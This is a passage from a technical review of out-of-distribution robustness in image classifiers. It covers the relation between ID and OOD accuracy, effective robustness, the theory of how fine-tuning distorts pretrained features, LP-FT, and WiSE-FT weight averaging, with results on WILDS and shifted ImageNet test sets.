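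Camelyon17 has no usable line. Models with 95% ID accuracy have OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. Miller and colleagues tried several changes to training to find out why:

| Training on Camelyon17 | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopping at the best ID validation score | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopping at the best OOD validation score | – | 0.46 |
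| Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes that imitate staining differences | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over ten runs barely changes the first row, so random variation between runs is not the main cause of the scatter. Pretraining on ImageNet removes even the weak correlation. The colour changes strengthen the correlation most and also raise OOD accuracy, which suggests that much of the scatter comes from how each network handles the colour of the stain. However, they also raise every model's ID accuracy, so the tight fit may not hold for less accurate models.

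Another possible cause of the poor fit on Camelyon17 is that its OOD test patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide look alike. Miller and colleagues imitated this with pictures of airplanes and cats, building test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly distorting a smaller number of originals. The fit was poor with only one or two originals per class (R² of 0.66) and much better with hundreds (R² of 0.94). Repetition in the training set mattered far less. The Camelyon17 test set may therefore behave like a much smaller one.

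### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the line into a yardstick. Let $\beta(x)$ be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above the line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))$$

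If someone modifies $f$ to make it more robust and gets a model $f'$, the relative robustness of $f'$ is the change in OOD accuracy:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)$$

A modification is useful only if both numbers are positive. The following example, based on a trick that Miller and colleagues describe, shows how a bad model can have a high $\rho$. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted is

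$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(0.9225\,\mathrm{logit}(x)-0.4896\big)$$

Suppose a model $f$ is exactly on this line, with 80% accuracy on ImageNet and therefore 68.8% on ImageNetV2. A second model $f'$ flips a coin for each image. On heads it gives the same answer as $f$, and on tails it picks one of the 1,000 classes at random.

| | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNetV2 (OOD) | Predicted OOD | $\rho$ | $\tau$ |
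|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 80.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 0 | – |
| $f'$ | 40.1% | 34.4% | 29.7% | +4.7 | −34 |

The coin-flipping model is wrong on about two-thirds of new images, yet it lies 4.7 points above the line. Among the more accurate ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, the standouts had effective robustness of only 1.1 to 2.1 points. The coin-flipping model lies above the line because the line is straight only on the rescaled axes. On ordinary axes, it curves below the straight segment between $f$ and random guessing, and any mixture of the two lies on that segment.

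Real models can show the same pattern. Taori and colleagues measured how small changes between neighbouring video frames affect networks' accuracy. Networks trained to resist deliberate pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such test. But the average relative robustness for ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points, so a user would have done better with the ordinary network on these frames.

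Zero-shot CLIP on iWildCam is probably another case. It scores slightly higher on OOD images than on ID images, which would put it above any line that stays below the diagonal, but both scores are too low to be useful.

Language model researchers have begun to make the same correction. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, a 2025 paper, compares models' scores across several OOD test sets after removing the part that ID performance predicts. Without that step, the scores would correlate simply because better models score higher on all the test sets.

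### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that raising ID accuracy on Camelyon17 sometimes lowers OOD accuracy, contrary to what the line suggests. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds, froze them and retrained only the final layer. Retraining each network with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, more epochs brought slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy.

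The differences in ID accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each one to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. Teney and colleagues attribute the fall to features that improve predictions at the training hospitals but worsen them at the new one, so relying on them more raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy.

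Teney and colleagues also explain how earlier work could miss inverse patterns, in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on new data. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found rising lines, vertical clouds and flat lines, but never a falling line. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, their own falling pattern turned into a vertical cloud. Four of five further datasets showed inverse patterns to some extent.

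This is a serious objection to treating the line as a general law, but Miller and colleagues had made a narrower claim. They conjecture a line for particular shifts, including FMoW's, and only for models trained in the standard way on ID data. They had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception. They had also followed networks on FMoW epoch by epoch, so the FMoW line is unlikely to result from looking only at fully trained models.

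The objection matters more for choosing models. Goyal and colleagues tune on ID data alone, which is sensible on FMoW but could discard the best OOD model on a task like Camelyon17. Similarly, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 to test measures that researchers use to predict how well a network will generalize, such as how sharply its loss rises when the weights change a little. A measure that works on ordinary test images may fail on corrupted ones, so ID evidence alone is not enough to choose between these measures.

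### How fine-tuning removes effective robustness

Pretrained models can rise above the line during fine-tuning and then fall back toward it. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured effective robustness after every epoch. It peaked partway through training and then faded. Networks trained from random weights never had a significant amount. The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining sets.

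Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, but some remained on two harder test sets. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions, and ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions. ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising as effective robustness fell, so a user who cares only about OOD accuracy would not have wanted to stop fine-tuning when effective robustness peaked.

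One explanation for the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning is that the network forgets what it learned in pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. By the time it reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the training kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved no more effective robustness. Reusing the pretraining classes and changing the order of easy and hard examples didn't help either.

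They also compared CLIP with a zero-shot classifier that had no text encoder. This classifier was a network pretrained on Google's collection of labelled images, with its classes matched to ImageNet's by hand-built rules. Its effective robustness was about the same as zero-shot CLIP's, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. CLIP's advantage on shifted photographs may therefore come more from not being trained on ImageNet than from learning from captions.

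None of these experiments used WILDS, but the fine-tuned networks of Miller and colleagues fit the pattern. On FMoW, they fall on the same line as the other models, as in the ImageNetV2 experiments. On iWildCam, they fall on a separate line, so some effect of pretraining remains after fine-tuning, as in the ObjectNet experiments.

Fine-tuning can also reduce OOD performance itself. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023), a network that reconstructs medical scans was trained on a varied collection and then fine-tuned on one new dataset. It did better on that dataset and worse on all the others. By contrast, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of fine-tuning across six kinds of image and finds the lowest OOD robustness for linear probing (61%) and the highest for full fine-tuning (73%). These figures are too large to be effective robustness,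 which is a distance above a line. Full fine-tuning may score highest simply because it makes models more accurate in general, so it could still reduce effective robustness.

### Choosing the ID test set for models with different pretraining data

Measuring effective robustness requires an ID score, and for a model such as CLIP it is unclear which test set is ID. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this choice can reverse the conclusion. It compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models did better on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but worse than ImageNet models with the same accuracy on held-out YFCC images. Each group looked more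 robust when the ID test came from the other group's training distribution, because its ID score on that test was low.

They replaced the line with a plane that uses both ID accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

For CLIP models trained on LAION, another web collection, average effective robustness over four OOD test sets fell from 5.96 points with the line to 0.00 with the plane. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 with the line to 0.982 with the plane.

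Part of that agreement is built in, since Shi and colleagues used the same models to fit the plane, and adding a second predictor cannot make a fit worse. Their test on downloaded models not used in the fitting is stronger evidence. For OpenCLIP's LAION models, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. CLIP models still do well on shifted photographs, but the explanation is now that they are accurate on a wider range of images to begin with.

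The method is hard to apply to WILDS. It requires knowing the training data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP. It also assumes that the ID test sets resemble each other more than they resemble the OOD set. This is reasonable when the ID sets are ImageNet and web photographs and the OOD set consists of sketches, but doubtful when the ID sets are ImageNet and iWildCam, because iWildCam's OOD images are camera-trap photographs much like its ID ones. Pretrained and from-scratch models may fall on separate lines on iWildCam partly because ID accuracy is measured only on camera-trap photographs, but adding a second axis for ImageNet accuracy would not settle whether this is so.

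## Theory: why accuracies line up and how fine-tuning damages pretrained features

Classical theory about distribution shift does not explain why so many models fall on one line. It usually bounds the gap between a model's ID and OOD accuracies by some measure of distance between the two distributions. Points scattered anywhere in a wide band around the diagonal would satisfy such a bound. Miller and colleagues found that their models fall on a narrow line away from the diagonal, so they looked for a simple kind of data for which they could prove that a line appears.

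### A Gaussian model of the line

Their model has two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. The cloud has its centre at $\mu$ for one class and at $-\mu$ for the other, and the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The distribution shift changes the centre and the spread:

$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma$$

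Here $\alpha$ rescales the difference between the classes in the training data, $\gamma$ rescales the noise, and $\beta$ sets how far the centres move along $\Delta$, a random unit vector.

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$ for some list of weights $\theta$. Its ID accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/(\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma))$, so the probit of its accuracy is the signal it picks up divided by the noise. The same calculation on the shifted data gives

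$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The term with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ is a straight line that all classifiers share. The remaining term depends on the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. If the classifier learned only from ID data, $\theta$ has nothing to do with $\Delta$, and two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Miller and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier's distance from the line is at most

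$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

In their simulation, $d$ is 100,000, $\sigma$ is about 0.032, $\alpha$ is 0.7, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1. A classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy has a probit of 1, so the line predicts an OOD probit of 0.7, or 75.8% accuracy. With $\delta=0.05$ the bound is 0.14, which allows OOD accuracies from 71% to 80%, though a typical classifier falls less than two points from the line. The bound grows slowly with the number of classifiers, reaching 0.23 for a thousand at once.

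Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also followed the line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

The model's line always passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, whereas the lines fitted to real datasets need an offset as well as a slope. The values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ also cannot be determined from a set of satellite images, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot predict which real shifts will produce a line. They prefer it to an earlier model by Recht and colleagues, in which every image has a "hardness" and every classifier a "skill". That model also gives a line on probit axes, but it is unclear what hardness corresponds to in an actual image.

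### How pretraining can lift a model off the line

The proof works only if $\theta$ is independent of $\Delta$, and pretraining data can break that condition. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution, centred near the shifted data, to the training set. OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. For each amount of extra data, the classifiers' accuracies lay roughly on a separate line.

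Very little information about the shift is enough to raise OOD accuracy substantially. With the numbers above, the lift in probit units is 15.8 times the cosine between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. For unrelated directions, that cosine is typically about 0.003. If pretraining raised it to 0.05, the example classifier's OOD accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 93.2% with no change in its ID accuracy.

This model can describe the measured results but doesn't yet explain them. Networks pretrained on ImageNet have their own line on iWildCam, as if ImageNet carried some information about how one camera site differs from another, but they have no line of their own on FMoW. An explanation would require an independent measurement of $\Delta$ for camera traps.

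The line can also disappear if the shift changes how noise is distributed across directions. Suppose the ID noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and the shift adds equal noise in all directions. A classifier that relies on directions with little ID noise does well on ID data but loses more accuracy under the shift than other classifiers, so ID accuracy no longer determines OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The fit between ID and OOD accuracy had an R² of 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, but only 0.44 when noise of similar strength was equal in all directions.

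### Why fine-tuning changes some features and not others

The Gaussian model has no separate fine-tuning stage, so it cannot be used to explain how a pretrained model loses its initial advantage. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed fine-tuning in a network simple enough for proofs.

Their network predicts a number $v^\top Bx$ from a $d$-dimensional input $x$. The matrix $B$ turns the input into $k$ features, and the final layer $v$ combines them. The correct answer is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$ for both ID and OOD inputs. Pretraining supplies a starting matrix $B_0$ close to $B_\star$. The training inputs span only $m$ of the $d$ dimensions, but OOD inputs can point in any direction. Kumar and colleagues suggest rough sizes of 10,000 for $d$, 5,000 for $m$ and 100 for $k$.

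Linear probing trains $v$ and keeps $B_0$. Full fine-tuning trains both by following the gradient of the squared error. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the correct answers in $Y$, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X$$

Every row of this matrix is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all of them, then $Xu=0$, and training never changes the features $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the others unchanged, but the same final layer has to work for both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

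The final layer and the features also change together, because $vv^\top-BB^\top$ stays constant under these gradients. If the final layer has to grow a lot, the features must grow too.

### An example in two dimensions

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing in which inputs have two coordinates and the network has one feature. The following numbers are invented to fit the drawing. All training inputs lie on the horizontal axis. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, $B_0=(0.8,\,0.6)$, and the correct answer is 0.75 times that feature, so the correct weights on the two coordinates are 0.60 and 0.45.

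Linear probing only has to find $v=0.75$. The horizontal data are enough for that, and the vertical weight is then also right.

Fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes $v$ and the first entry of $B$, which we can call $b$. The second entry stays at 0.6. Training stops when $vb=0.60$. Because $v^2-b^2$ keeps its starting value of $-0.64$, the only solution with a positive $b$ is $v=0.6$ and $b=1$. The vertical weight is then $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, which is 20% too low. Other starting values can do much worse:

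| Starting $v$ | Final $v$ | Final $B$ | Horizontal weight (correct: 0.60) | Vertical weight (correct: 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, from linear probing | 0.75 | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.60 | (1.00, 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.86 | (0.32, 0.60) | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| −1 | −0.90 | (−0.67, 0.60) | 0.60 | −0.54 |

All four networks fit the training data perfectly, and they would perform equally well on an ID test set, which also lies on the horizontal axis. The network whose final layer starts at −1, an ordinary value for random initialization, gets the sign wrong on every vertical input.

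### The lower bound on OOD error

For the general case, Kumar and colleagues proved that at every moment of fine-tuning

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\,\varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

$L_{\mathrm{ood}}$ is the average squared error on OOD data, and $w_\star=B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the correct weight vector. $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The cosine measures how much the pretrained features overlap with directions absent from the training data. $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features.

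The bound depends on the starting final layer $v_0$ through $\varphi^2=|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$, which is zero if $v_0$ is already correct and usually large if it is random. For the two-dimensional example with $v_0=0$, the right-hand side is 0.083 (taking $\Sigma$ as the identity), just below the actual error of 0.09, although the theorem strictly assumes more than two dimensions.

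The proof uses the fact that fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in directions without training data, so the predictions there are right only if the final layer reaches $v_\star$. But moving the final layer that far also changes the features in the directions with training data, which makes the predictions there wrong. In the example, $v$ reaches 0.75 only if $b$ grows to 1.10, which would make the horizontal weight 0.82 instead of 0.60. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not help.

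As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. Fine-tuning has the lower ID error whenever the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the training data, while linear probing keeps them frozen and trains only a new final layer.

Because of the $-\epsilon$ term, the bound is uninformative unless the pretrained features are quite accurate. In the example, an error of about five degrees in the direction of $B_0$ is already too much. If the correct vertical weight were 0.36 instead of 0.45, $B_0$ would be about six degrees off. The training data would be exactly the same, but fine-tuning from $v=0$ would be exactly right, and linear probing would have the error of 0.09 instead.

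### Linear probing first, then fine-tuning

The bound is largest when the final layer starts far from its optimal value. LP-FT starts it closer by training only the final layer on frozen features (linear probing) before fine-tuning the whole network. The gradient for $B$ is proportional to the remaining training errors, and linear probing has already removed most of them, so fine-tuning should change the features less.

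With perfect features, the linear probing step of LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) leaves no training error. The gradient is then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing, and the OOD error is also zero. Kumar and colleagues could prove a guarantee for LP-FT only in this case, where linear probing alone would do equally well. With imperfect features, they have a lower bound on the error of ordinary fine-tuning but no upper bound on the error of LP-FT, so the evidence for LP-FT on real networks is experimental.

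### Tests on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the accuracy of the three methods on ten OOD test sets. They used a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50s for everything else, and chose all settings using ID data. Some of the ResNets were pretrained with MoCo-v2, which learns from unlabeled images.

| Training data and OOD test data | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
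|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL (similar classes, other photographs) | MoCo-v2 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 (a close copy) | MoCo-v2 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 (unseen subtypes of 30 categories) | MoCo-v2 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 (unseen subtypes of 17 animal groups) | MoCo-v2 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet (sketches, tested on photographs, paintings and clip art) | CLIP | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
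| FMoW (North America, tested on Africa and Europe) | Unlabelled FMoW images | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet, average of four shifted test sets | CLIP | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Average of all ten test sets | | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

On ID data the order changes, with fine-tuning averaging 85.1%, linear probing 82.9% and LP-FT 85.7%. Nearly nine-tenths of the seven-point OOD gap between linear probing and fine-tuning comes from DomainNet and two of the ImageNet test sets, ImageNet-R and a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers. All three tests use CLIP features and involve classifying everyday objects, which suits a model trained on web images.

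Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the mechanism in their theory explained their results. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on OOD data raised fine-tuning's average OOD accuracy to only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way. With a weaker pretrained network on Living-17, fine-tuning beat linear probing on OOD images, 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is tiny, as the theory would suggest.

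Measurements of the features match the linear model less closely. In the linear model, features in directions without training data do not move at all, but in the Living-17 network, fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images almost 90% as far as those of ID images. The linear model exaggerates the difference because real OOD images share many directions with the training images. The effect of the final layer is much clearer, since LP-FT moved both sets of features about one-twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

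Simpler ways of protecting the features recovered part of the OOD accuracy lost in fine-tuning. On Living-17, fine-tuning reached 78% OOD accuracy and LP-FT reached 82.6%. Using a learning rate ten times higher for the final layer gave 80.4%, and penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights gave 80.0%.

FMoW is weak support for the theory. Kumar and colleagues used a network pretrained on unlabelled FMoW satellite images because they wanted features that suited the task and expected that fine-tuning might do better with ImageNet features. Even with this network, fine-tuning's score was uncertain, at 32.0% ± 3.5 points. When they chose settings on OOD data, fine-tuning beat linear probing, 40.2% to 37.1%. FMoW was also the only dataset on which fine-tuning changed the OOD features more than the ID ones. These scores should not be compared with worst-region accuracies, because they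 do not come from the official WILDS split.

### Why full fine-tuning wins on WILDS

With CLIP features and the official WILDS splits, the order of linear probing and fine-tuning reverses. Goyal and colleagues report these scores for ViT-B/16:

| Dataset and metric | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ID, accuracy | 79.9% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet, average of five shifted test sets | 57.2% | 54.8% | 60.5% |
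| iWildCam ID, macro F1 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| iWildCam OOD, macro F1 | 31.1 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| FMoW ID, accuracy | 48.2% | 68.5% | 68.4% |
| FMoW OOD, worst-region accuracy | 30.5% | 39.2% | 40.4% |

The most likely reason is that the theorem assumes good features, which CLIP seems to lack for satellite images. On ID data, where distortion does no harm, linear probing trails fine-tuning by 1.5 points on ImageNet, 3.6 on iWildCam and 20.3 on FMoW. On OOD data, fine-tuning is 2.4 points worse than linear probing on ImageNet, but 3.9 points better on iWildCam and 8.7 better on FMoW. Fine-tuning therefore does better OOD, relative to linear probing, on the datasets where linear probing trails further ID. This pattern fits the theory, though three datasets with three different metrics are thin evidence.

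Feature quality cannot be the whole explanation, because the same CIFAR-10 networks do better with linear probing on STL but with fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.1. The size of the shift also matters. Kumar and colleagues trained only on satellite images of North America, whereas the official FMoW training set covers every region. On both WILDS datasets, much of what varies in the OOD images probably also varies in the training images, which leaves fewer directions in which distorted features can reduce OOD accuracy.

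Goyal and colleagues also started fine-tuning from the sentence embeddings instead of a random final layer, which should limit distortion on ImageNet. Their fine-tuned model trails linear probing by 2.4 points on the shifted test sets, compared with 10 points for Kumar and colleagues' model, which started from a random final layer, though the recipes and test sets differ too. On iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP does badly, the sentence embeddings are far from a good final layer, so starting from them is a poor explanation for fine-tuning's success there.

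The theory can be made to fit any result, because fine-tuning's success can always be attributed to poor pretrained features. A fair test would choose the measure of feature quality in advance, then compare models with different pretraining on one official WILDS split.

LP-FT adds little on these two datasets. It gains 1.2 points on FMoW's OOD images and loses 0.3 on iWildCam's, both within the noise between runs. This makes sense if the main problem on FMoW is missing features, because LP-FT protects pretrained features but does not by itself add new ones. FLYP, which fine-tunes with the pretraining loss, scores slightly higher than LP-FT on both datasets.

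### Later theory

Kumar and colleagues assume that the correct answer depends on the input in the same way everywhere. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data and each then adapts it to its own. It also analyses a two-layer linear network, but lets the relation between input and answer differ between organisations, whether or not their inputs differ too. In its experiments, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning, and models whose features changed more lost more accuracy on the organisations' combined data.

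*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies the case that matters more for FMoW, where the task needs a feature that pretraining never learned. The network is no longer linear, since each neuron computes $\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$ for some weights $w$. The correct answer is a sum of $m+1$ such neurons, and pretraining has found $m$ of them exactly. Fine-tuning has to turn one spare neuron, which starts with tiny random weights, into the missing one.

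They let the output weights adjust infinitely faster than the neurons, an extreme version of giving the final layer a higher learning rate. A neuron's length then never changes, and the neuron turns at a speed inversely proportional to its squared length. A spare neuron 100 times shorter than the others therefore turns 10,000 times as fast under a gradient of the same size. In the limit, only the spare neuron moves, so it learns the missing feature while the pretrained ones stay in place. The number of training examples needed is proportional to the input dimension $d$ and does not depend on $m$, whereas a network that starts from random weights needs more examples than this.

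LP-FT does not reach zero test error in this setting. Before the spare neuron has learned anything, the best output weights for the pretrained neurons are too large because they compensate for the missing one. With ten pretrained neurons, each weight is about 8% too large. Linear probing finds these inflated weights and fine-tuning starts from them, whereas in the two-timescale scheme they shrink to their correct values as the new feature appears.

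This result makes the advice to probe first less certain when the pretrained features are incomplete, as CLIP's seem to be on FMoW. But Boursier and Flammarion assume that the target function's neurons are all perpendicular to each other, and they draw test inputs from the same distribution as the fine-tuning inputs. Their result therefore concerns learning a new feature from few examples, and does not show how well that feature works on images from a later year or another place.

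## Experiments that average the weights of models

LP-FT is meant to limit the damage to pretrained features during fine-tuning, whereas weight averaging moves the model part of the way back toward its pretrained weights after fine-tuning. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning).

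### The WiSE-FT algorithm

Let $\theta_0$ be all the weights of the zero-shot classifier, meaning the image encoder and the final layer made from sentence embeddings. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$ and produces new weights $\theta_1$. WiSE-FT then computes

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

separately for every weight. If a weight is 0.20 in the zero-shot model and 0.30 in the fine-tuned one, $\alpha=0.5$ sets it to 0.25. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no longer to run, and trying another value of $\alpha$ requires no further training.

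If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Both models then give an image the same embedding $g$, and with final layers $W_0$ and $W_1$ the class scores are

$$g^\top\big((1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1\big)=(1-\alpha)\,g^\top W_0+\alpha\,g^\top W_1$$

Suppose the zero-shot layer gives a camera-trap image a score of 27 for impala and 24 for ocelot, and the trained layer gives it 20 and 22 (the numbers are invented). At $\alpha=0.5$, the averages are 23.5 and 23, so the prediction is impala. At $\alpha=0.8$, they are 21.4 and 22.4, so the prediction is ocelot. When the models disagree, a larger gap between a model's scores gives that model more influence.

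Averaging helps if each model has larger gaps on the images it classifies better than the other does. Wortsman and colleagues found that pattern on ImageNet and its shifted test sets. The trained layer had the larger average gap on ImageNet, and the zero-shot layer had the larger one under distribution shift. Averaging gave its biggest gain over the trained model on a set of video frames, again when only the final layer was trained. The zero-shot model scored 95.8%, the trained model 66.5% and the average of the two 89.7%.

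### Why the path between the two models stays accurate

Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so averaging weights no longer equals averaging outputs. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a useless network. For example, the first neuron might detect stripes and the second spots in one network, and the reverse in the other. Both neurons in the averaged network would then respond equally to stripes and spots, so the final layer could not tell a zebra from a leopard.

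Fine-tuned networks avoid this problem because they start from the same pretrained weights, so each neuron probably keeps roughly the same role. Neyshabur and colleagues found that error stays low along the straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned copies of one network. Wortsman and colleagues later found something similar between a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and five shifted test sets, accuracy at every $\alpha$ was at least the weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

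That is easy to achieve, since choosing one of the two models at random for each image would do it. With CLIP ViT-B/16, averaging the weights does much better. At $\alpha=0.5$, the averaged model has a mean accuracy of 63.0% on the shifted sets, compared with 58.1% for the zero-shot model and 53.8% for the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues do not prove that this must happen, and they leave the shape of the path as an open problem.

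Morelli and colleagues measured how much of the pretrained model's internal structure remains after fine-tuning and weight averaging, using a similarity score that is 1 for representations that differ only by rotation and scaling. Fine-tuning lowered a CLIP model's similarity to its zero-shot version to 0.40. Averaging the two models' weights raised it to 0.83, while averaging their image representations raised it only to 0.67. This suggests that weight averaging reverses part of the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described.

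### How researchers choose α

The best $\alpha$ depends on which score one wants to maximise, as these results of Wortsman and colleagues for ViT-B/16 show:

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet accuracy (ID) | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% |

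Wortsman and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.5 when nothing is known about the task. They also report results for an "optimal" $\alpha$, which in their ImageNet tables is the value that maximises the reported score. Those results show the most that tuning $\alpha$ could gain, but a user without labelled OOD images could not find that value.

Goyal and colleagues instead try ten values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on ID validation data. A user can copy this procedure, but it tends to select too high an $\alpha$ for OOD accuracy, because the model trained on ID images has an advantage on them. In the table, ID accuracy peaks at an $\alpha$ of around 0.7, where OOD accuracy is about three points below its best. Even if averaging shows no gain under this procedure, another $\alpha$ may still have raised the OOD score.

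The gain from averaging also depends on how well the fine-tuning hyperparameters were chosen. On ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues found that changing the learning rate tenfold altered ID accuracy by only 0.3 points but OOD accuracy by up to 8 points. Averaging made up for a badly chosen learning rate. Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs, stopping early, or penalising movement away from the pretrained weights never did better than varying $\alpha$.

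WiSE-FT with $\alpha=0.5$ raised the average accuracy of CLIP's largest version, ViT-L/14@336px, on the shifted ImageNet sets from 68.6% to 76.9%, and its ImageNet accuracy from 86.2% to 86.8%.

### Results on FMoW and iWildCam

Wortsman and colleagues also tested ViT-L/14@336px with full fine-tuning on the two WILDS datasets:

| Dataset and metric | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, $\alpha=0.5$ | WiSE-FT, optimal $\alpha$ |
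|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW ID, accuracy | 28.0% | 73.3% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| FMoW OOD, worst-region accuracy | 23.8% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| iWildCam ID, macro F1 | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam OOD, macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |

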